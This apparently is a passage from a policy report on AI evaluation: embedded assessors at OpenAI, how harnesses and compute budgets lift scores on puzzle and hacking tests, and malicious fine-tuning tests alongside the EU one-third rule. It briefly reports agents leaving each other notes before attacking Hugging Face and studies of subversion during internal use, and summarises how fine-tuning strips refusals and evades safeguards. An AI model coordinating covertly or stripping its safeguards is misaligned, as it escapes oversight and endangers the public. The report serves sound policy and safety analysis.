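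OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, which softens the staffing restriction somewhat. The claim about standards is partly true, because nobody has an established method for this work and no law defines it. But Altman himself had set a standard in September, and GovAI had described in some detail what it would involve. METR had also made a proposal in October, and Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

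OpenAI still had reasonable grounds for starting small. It had to find out how to protect other companies' data, keep assessors out of unrelated projects and provide computing power, and it had no legal duty to invite anyone. A narrow assessment with a published result would be more useful than broad access that produced nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides a fair test for the next phase when it says that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

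Anthropic made the first pledge, but OpenAI appeared to be the first to act on the idea, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë* on 16 November. METR had spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, but that was a single pilot and gave nobody a continuing place in the company. It is unclear whether Anthropic had a permanent team by December, which organisation would supply it, or what it could publish. Amodei did propose that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

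### Whether a government hears of it

Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's disputes about access or redactions. Transluce's published terms list no government recipient. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not overseeing the company as closely as intended under the restructuring agreements. It suspects that the nonprofit may lack the necessary staff and access, though it accepts that much of the relevant information is not public. If the group is right, the committee may struggle to act on unresolved concerns, and Transluce has no further body to take them to.

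Officials can read whatever the assessors publish, but they may have to wait for it. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027. If its report takes as long as the summary of the summer's monitoring pilot did, it will appear in late March. In 2026, only 60 days passed between the first note that OpenAI's agents left for each other and the start of their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI itself could hear of a problem the same day because its assessors work in the building.

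A finding might also reach California through OpenAI's quarterly summary, which covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use and could therefore include an outsider's. Apollo's work on whether models have attempted subversion during internal use comes close to this subject, but Transluce's review of test quality probably doesn't. OpenAI would write the summary and could leave out most of the evidence.

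Investigators with subpoena powers could demand an assessor's records, but they would first need a reason to ask. An alarmed assessor could instead approach officials directly, which is why Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements preserve whistleblowing rights. The protections in California's law cover certain employees of the developer, so someone employed by METR or Apollo probably falls outside them and would have to rely on the contract or other laws.

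OpenAI has linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers an external auditor. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it has committed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company can meet that commitment without sending the results to any agency. Mowshowitz considers it plausible that the November programme satisfies the accord, even though it falls short of Altman's pledge.

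### What a resident inspector has that an assessor lacks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Bank examiners have a continuous presence at American institutions with more than $500 billion in assets, and American slaughterhouses cannot produce meat for human consumption unless a federal inspector is present. The law requires these businesses to admit the inspectors. The inspectors are government officials, so someone in government knows about a fault as soon as an inspector finds it.

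Some of OpenAI's restrictions are common in other kinds of inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but a country can refuse individual inspectors and have its own people accompany those it accepts. European Central Bank inspectors work to a scope set in advance and have read-only access to the inspected bank's systems. Nuclear regulators keep sensitive details out of public documents. So OpenAI's approval of staff and its right to redact do not by themselves make an assessment worthless.

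A government inspector, such as a nuclear regulator, still has the full report after removing a passage from the public version. But if OpenAI removes a passage from Transluce's report, the public can't read it, and neither can officials unless someone sends them the original.

Assessors' dependence on the company for future access is probably a bigger problem than payment. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing power, equipment and workspace, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI to invite it back. The two have not settled the details of the deeper assessment they intend for early 2027. A resident inspector doesn't need the plant's goodwill to return, because the regulator makes the assignment. Long postings can make inspectors too sympathetic to the people they watch, but rotation and limits on later employment reduce that risk.

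Governments would find it hard to copy the nuclear model soon. Placing two resident inspectors at each of the five developers that have agreements with the American testing centre would take ten people. That may be too few, since Apollo is sending six people to examine one subject at one company. Six at each developer would take 30. The inspectors would also need skills that the companies themselves pay very well for.

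An easier change would be to give a government institute, as well as the developer's board, the unredacted reports that assessors already write. The institute would learn about internal models without placing anyone inside a company, though it would need secure storage and a few people able to understand the reports. Developers would probably resist because their regulators and opponents in court might then seek the same documents. Under a voluntary arrangement, developers could respond by agreeing to narrower assessments.

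## Same model, different scores: what tools, scaffolding and computing budgets add after release

Assessors inside a company can study a model closely, but people can later get much better results from it without changing its weights. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests for AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same test.

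### One model, two harnesses

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score measures how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so a score of 62.7% does not mean that the model won 62.7% of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's models the same plain interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long (compaction).

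| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
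| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort without it, and it cost less at every setting. Running a model does not change its weights, so the adapter improved the results only by changing the model's input.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July. It reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and sells the service that includes both settings,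 but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. The higher score is more useful to a government that wants to know what people could do with a model, since OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

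### An outsider's gain over existing models

People outside the developer can also find such gains. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that one independent researcher built from three companies' existing models. ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier test in the series. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

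Land's system has GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt each puzzle in different ways. Some attempts use text, some use a slightly distorted picture, and some involve writing a program. The system makes up to 29 attempts but stops early if the first ones agree. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts and the reasoning behind them, and each picks the two most promising answers. The system adds up their choices and submits two guesses, as the test allows.

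In February 2026, ARC Prize announced that it had verified a score of 72.9% for Land's system on puzzles he had not seen. The best single model on the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. Ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest setting scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle. Land's system scored 20 points higher but cost $38.99 a puzzle, about 20 times as much, though failed requests to OpenAI's servers probably inflated its cost.

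Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.2. His paper has not been peer reviewed, and he notes that newer models soon narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. But for a while, one person working alone had a more capable system, at least on these puzzles, than any of the three companies whose models he used.

### How a fixed model gets better results

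Tools let a model test its guesses. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find its way, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. Without tools, it would have had to keep all of this in its notes.

Memory matters because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. On a long task, it will eventually lose its early findings unless the harness saves them. Compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, lets the model continue past that limit, though a poor summary may leave out a detail it needs later.

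Repeated attempts help most when the model gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, UK AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Letting models submit further answers raised their success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points without it.

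A user can also divide a computing budget among separate attempts. On the same exam, ten short attempts produced at least one right answer to 61% of the questions, compared with 42% for one long attempt using the same total budget. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, splitting the budget raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and some of the newest models did slightly worse with the split. Those problems need long, connected work, so a short attempt often ends before it makes useful progress.

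Several agents can divide the work. One copy of a model might plan, others carry out the steps, and another check the results, as the judges do in Land's system. This helps if the checker catches mistakes that the others miss, but copies of one model tend to miss the same ones. Land found that on the hardest puzzles most attempts often agreed on a wrong answer. His judges solved seven more puzzle grids than a majority vote would have.

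All of these methods use inference compute, which testers usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A larger budget allows longer work, more attempts or more agents. The additional gain from better scaffolding has varied. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised success on a software engineering test by almost 40% over the best model with basic scaffolding, but that the gap later narrowed.

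### Putting the gains in a common unit

It is hard to compare ten extra points on a mathematics test with ten on a hacking test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect:

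1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its performance without the improvement.
2. Measure its performance again with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model would need to reach the second result without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues give an example from school mathematics problems. A small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, chose the best. This combination beat a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) that answered directly. OpenAI had trained both versions on the same amount of text, so their training computation was proportional to their size, and Davidson and colleagues calculated that training the larger one had taken 26 times as much. (This ratio fits a small model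 of 6.7 billion parameters, which they round to 6 billion.) Because the small model won with the second model's help, the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Training the second model took about 0.05% of the computation used for the original training, but each answer took roughly 200 times as much computation to produce.

These figures describe models that are now several generations old. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also vary by task. A model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a translator answered factual and mathematical questions better than a model trained with 20 times as much computation, but it hardly improved at translation.

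The idea is still useful for judging laws that count training computation. Nobody has established that a 26-fold gain holds for larger models. If it did, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could match one at California's threshold of 10^26 on that kind of task.

### Whether the gains carry over from puzzles to hacking

A sceptic could object that being good at puzzles doesn't make a model dangerous. ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself says they don't represent real-world complexity. McFadyen and colleagues provide some support for this objection. When they raised computing budgets far above the usual level, scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 0.3 points on a medical test and on one of two software engineering tests. Gains on one kind of task are therefore poor evidence of gains on another.

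UK AISI has also directly measured how computing budgets affect hacking performance. It tested ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 small hacking tasks. Each model had to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and was told only whether it had succeeded. Every model made five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models' scores were still rising at that limit.

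UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, reported that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. The average attempt cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

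UK AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less, so progress from one model to the next appeared about 60% faster with the larger budget.

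Larger simulations gave similar results. *The Last Ones* is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

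The newest evidence comes from Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and no planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The 50-million-token limit used for the smaller tasks would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded.

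These results are fairly good evidence against the objection for attacks on unmonitored networks. The simulations had no human defenders, and in Zero Energy a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. On a defended network, a failed attempt can raise an alarm, so an attacker may not get the many tries that a large computing budget would allow. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but could not break into fully hardened targets. It was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%.

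The hacking results also concern computing budgets more than scaffolding. UK AISI used fairly simple scaffolding and expects better scaffolding to help, but nobody has published a hacking comparison as clean as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores. The hacking results are even weaker evidence about biology. UK AISI suspects that extra computation helps less where feedback is delayed or unreliable, and a laboratory experiment can take days to produce a result.

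### What a government test result covers

A test result therefore holds only for a particular scaffold, budget and date. If a government institute reports that a model succeeded at 30% of hacking tasks, officials also need to know which tools the model had, how many tokens and attempts it could use, and whether it was told when an attempt failed.

Leaving out which harness was used can quickly mislead people. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. In that comparison Astra's score is almost 13 times as high as Sol's, but with the same harness it was eight times as high, which is still a large improvement.

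The date matters partly because developers keep changing a model's weights under the same name. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a second simulated network that no model had solved before. Token prices also change. If they halve, an attacker can buy twice as many tokens with the same money, and on UK AISI's figures the success rate rises by another step.

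UK AISI caps some tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. A low cap is fine for tracking a trend, as long as nobody reads the result as the most the model can do.

### Testing at several budgets

UK AISI now tests models at several computing budgets and is trying to predict results at high budgets from results at lower ones. Results at the low end show what a criminal with little money could do, and results at the high end show what a state could do.

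UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times as many tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, two more doublings, to 200 million tokens, would raise the rate to about 41%. This projection is much more informative than the 5% alone, but the curve could flatten before 200 million tokens. Extrapolation also fails for a task the model has never solved, because there is no curve to extend, and it cannot predict what a new harness would add.

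Computing cost is a minor obstacle. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which even the American centre could afford. UK AISI has also released a tool called optstop that stops tests where the results are precise enough and continues them where they are not. Time is a bigger obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so testers given two days of access by a developer would have time for about one round of attempts, even if they all ran at once.

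### Safety margins

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. The size of the buffer should depend on how the tests were run. Suppose a government decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can reliably complete 14-hour hacking tasks. If its testers allow only 2.5 million tokens, UK AISI's results suggest that the government should act when a model can reliably complete tasks of about two hours. If they allow 50 million, the buffer can be much smaller, although it should still leave room for better scaffolding.

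A wide margin would restrict some useful models that never become dangerous. Developers would object, and they would be right to if the margin came from a weak test that the government could have improved for a few thousand dollars. Margins make the most sense for gains that testers cannot measure in advance, such as those from harnesses that nobody has built yet.

### Retesting and notice of product changes

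The other approach is to test again when something important changes. The American agreements allow this, and the European Code lists new tools and more inference compute as possible reasons to update a report. An institute could set its own triggers in advance, such as a new version of the weights, a halving of the price per token, or a large jump in a public test score with a new harness. Prices and public test scores are easy to check without the developer's help. The institute could first rerun a small set of tasks, then repeat the whole assessment only if the results had changed.

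New versions of the weights are harder to spot from outside, so notice from developers would help. A company could tell the institute before it gives a model better memory, longer working sessions or access to more tools. It could also tell testers which settings its own products use. OpenAI says ARC-AGI-3 was not the first case in which it found an outside tester using a generic harness that discarded the model's reasoning. A government tester could easily make the same mistake and conclude that a model was much weaker than the product customers were using.

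Developers cannot give notice of what they don't know about. Land combined models from three companies, so a notice from any one of them would have covered only part of his system. Because he published his code, an institute could have tried the same method on hacking tasks.

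## Fine-tuning after release: the gpt-oss test and the European one-third rule

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike the method Land used to get better results. Before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as good as possible at hazardous biology and hacking, to see how dangerous it would become. A month before the release, the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's legal duties. The Commission's test depends on how much computation the fine-tuning uses, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model becomes.

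### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still have the information in its weights, and a copy without refusals will provide it, which makes the copy more dangerous but no more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a GovAI paper by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), cites research showing that people can undo safety training cheaply, and sometimes by accident, while training on harmless data. Such copies are common. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under one popular label for them.

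Fine-tuning can also restore an ability that the developer suppressed. Developers can train a finished model to do badly in a hazardous field, but much of the knowledge usually stays in the weights, and a little more training brings the ability back. Fine-tuning can instead add an ability the model never had, for instance through training on expert material or with a new tool.

Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning can mix up these effects. The released gpt-oss model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, so almost any fine-tuning that removed the refusals would have looked like a huge gain in capability. To measure the actual gain, a tester needs a third version of the model that has lost its refusals but is otherwise unchanged.

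### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers would have.

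They first made a version that almost never refused requests. For biology, they trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve finding hidden text and are similar to UK AISI's small hacking tasks.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" risk level defined in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

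The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing. It did better than the human expert baseline on long written questions but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser, so the biology training probably added fairly little.

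Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

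According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the original models but not the fine-tuned ones.

### The limits of the comparison

OpenAI did not fine-tune the three rival open-weight models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the conclusion that releasing it added little to what attackers could already download. But the test did not measure how dangerous the rivals would become with the same fine-tuning.

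Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with existing models. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last, a series of releases could take open-weight models to High without any single release looking like a big step. Developers therefore also need to judge a model's absolute risk.

The test could also have underestimated the worst case. The training sets were small, the hacking examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffolding was basic. The hacking result is also out of date. No model solved the simulated networks without hints in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra has since solved UK AISI's much harder Zero Energy simulation. Fine-tuning may have done little for gpt-oss because the model lacked general skills to build on, and a stronger open-weight model might gain much more from the same training.

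Later reviews have adopted the idea behind the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

A newer experiment suggests that a model's worst-case risk can grow after its release. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that four open-weight models improved at hazardous tasks after researchers fine-tuned them on harmless-looking chemistry answers from a more capable closed model. The closed model's safeguards offered little protection because the requests looked innocent. As a check, the researchers repeated the training with the open-weight models' own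 answers. A test before release cannot include answers from closed models that don't exist yet, so an old open-weight model may become more useful to an attacker each time the best closed models improve.

### Removing the knowledge before training

If suppressed knowledge is so easy to restore, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this approach. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats.

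Their filter flagged each document that contained enough terms from a list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version, used in the last part of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which put some of them back. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

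They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text. This quickly restored the suppressed knowledge in models protected only by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous material, but not in the filtered models.

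The filter failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then did well, much like the unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two defences complement each other, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it. An expert could, but a novice might still need the model to explain it.

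They also claim little for the 10,000-step figure, because the attacks took about 17 hours on two chips and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing time, since the hazardous-biology datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. The chemistry experiment weakens that argument somewhat, because a closed model generated the training material.

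It is unclear whether filtering would work as well on a large commercial model. These models were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and answered questions about fairly harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. Halving a dataset may still leave a large model enough to learn from.

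### How the one-third rule works

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, who is normally its developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

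If a developer trained a model with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), the one-third threshold would be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP would use about 1/150,000 of that amount.

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the line at a third of a legal threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which puts the line at about 3.3 × 10^24. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes a much stricter earlier draft, with a fixed line of around 3 × 10^21 FLOP for becoming the provider of a modified model.

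The table converts these amounts into time on 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at full speed.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Multiple of the fine-tune | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example fine-tune | 10^21 | 1 | 100 seconds |
| Line in the 2025 draft | 3 × 10^21 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| Line if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 | 4 days |
| One third of the original run | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150,000 | 177 days |
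| Original run | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460,000 | 532 days |

A modifier who doesn't know how much computation the developer used therefore faces a threshold 46 times lower than one who does. This gives modifiers an incentive, which the Commission probably didn't intend, to ask the developer for the figure.

### What the Commission wanted from it

The Commission deliberately set the threshold high. Its *General FAQ* explains that most people who fine-tune a model should not take on a provider's duties. Williams and colleagues noted in March 2025 that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. Requiring a hospital or a two-person start-up to file documents for every fine-tune would create a lot of paperwork while doing little to improve safety.

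A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold must document the changes and the new training data, and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission reasoned that a modification that large would probably change the model significantly and use a lot of new data, and that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the change in risk. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. It accepted that few modifications would currently cross the threshold, but expected more to do so in future.

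As a way of sharing out paperwork, this is sensible. It is less useful for finding dangerous modifications.

### Why computation is a poor sign of danger

In its guidelines, the Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It is probably a worse proxy for fine-tuning than for original training. A developer that uses ten times as much computation to train a new model usually gets a better one, but the effect of a fine-tune depends mostly on what the data contains and what the model could already do.

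Williams and colleagues, drawing on estimates by Davidson and colleagues, report that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If computation is proportional to cost, a typical fine-tune is at least 33 times too small to reach the one-third threshold. *Deep Ignorance* allows a more direct comparison, because its attacks used 305 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, or about 0.06% of the original amount. Training the same model takes roughly the same computation per token, so these attacks were about 600 times too small to reach the threshold. Many safeguards added after training would still have failed against them.

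The rule can also cover changes that add little danger. For example, a company that used more than a third of the original computation to teach a model several new languages would become a provider. Scaffolding and inference compute do not count toward the threshold because they involve no training.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning towards existing legal thresholds once it exceeds 15% of the original computation, whether in one fine-tune or several combined. Adding up successive fine-tunes would stop a developer from avoiding the rule by splitting a large fine-tune into smaller ones. But 15% of the example model's training computation is 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 69,000 times the computation used in the example fine-tune. No plausible percentage would cover a small, dangerous modification without also covering almost everyone else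 who fine-tunes a model.

Below the one-third threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for the modified model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines address this, and infers that the duties stay with the original provider, even if it had no part in the change. That could work for a developer that controls its weights, but it would make developers of open-weight models responsible for copies they cannot see.

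The Commission has some room to act on a small but dangerous fine-tune, but only if it learns that the modified model exists. The guidelines are not binding, and the one-third line is only an indicator. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. It has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

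### Testing the altered model instead

An alternative is to measure what the modified model can do. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission, suggest scoring the original and modified models on several broad capabilities and adding up the absolute differences. If the total exceeds a set limit, the modified model could count as new.

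This suits a law about general-purpose models, but it could miss the most worrying cases. Suppose a fine-tune raises a model's success rate on one hazardous biology task by 30 points and changes each of four broad capability scores by one point, for a total difference of only four points. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for detecting improvement at a few specific tasks. They also describe comparing the original and fine-tuned models' answers question by question, which would work better here if the questions came from the hazardous field.

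A capability trigger could therefore begin with a short test in biology and hacking and require a full assessment only if the score rises by a set amount. Even a short test would be a burden if everyone who modifies a model had to run it, so a regulator might limit it to people who fine-tune highly capable models on scientific or security data. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict the limits of a behaviour change from the amount of fine-tuning, so a simple calculation could not replace the test. The test would also miss people who fine-tune a model to build a weapon, because they will not report their results.

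### Duties on fine-tuning services

For some fine-tuning, the customer supplies the data and a company trains the model on its own servers. MLex's *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* gives the example of Mistral AI, a French developer with a platform for customising its open-source and commercial models. Such a host knows who the customer is, has the training data, and can test the result before the customer uses it. The law could require hosts to run these tests, keep records and report worrying results to a government institute.

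Checking the fine-tuning data would not be enough. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and the data checks did not catch them. The training material in the chemistry experiment also looked harmless. Hosts would do better to test the fine-tuned model, which would also show whether an honest customer had weakened its safeguards by accident.

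The European guidelines do not settle who counts as the modifier in these cases, but they suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. If that makes the host the modifier, and the host also built the model, no amount of fine-tuning would create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third rule does not apply to the original provider, whose later training always counts as part of the same model. The developer's existing duties would continue, which may be enough if regulators read them as covering customers' versions.

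Duties on hosts would work best for closed models, because customers can fine-tune them only through the host. A customer who dislikes the host's checks can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it privately.

### Sharing the developer's own stress test

The best time to test an open-weight model for malicious fine-tuning is before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights. OpenAI showed with gpt-oss that a developer can do this testing before release. But it designed the test, ran it and judged the result itself, though SecureBio and other outsiders helped with parts of the work.

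A government institute could learn much more from such a test if the developer shared the details. It would want separate scores for the released model, the version without refusals and the version trained for harm, and the amount of training each one took. If scores were still rising when the developer stopped training, that would suggest a richer attacker could push them higher. The developer could also let the institute query the fine-tuned model on secure machines, so officials could run their own classified tests.

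Repeating the whole test would take about a tenth of the American centre's annual budget if it cost $1 million, the bottom of the range that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker. UK AISI could afford a few such tests. It would make more sense for developers to pay for the main test and for institutes to check parts of it, then retest the published weights when a much stronger closed model appears.

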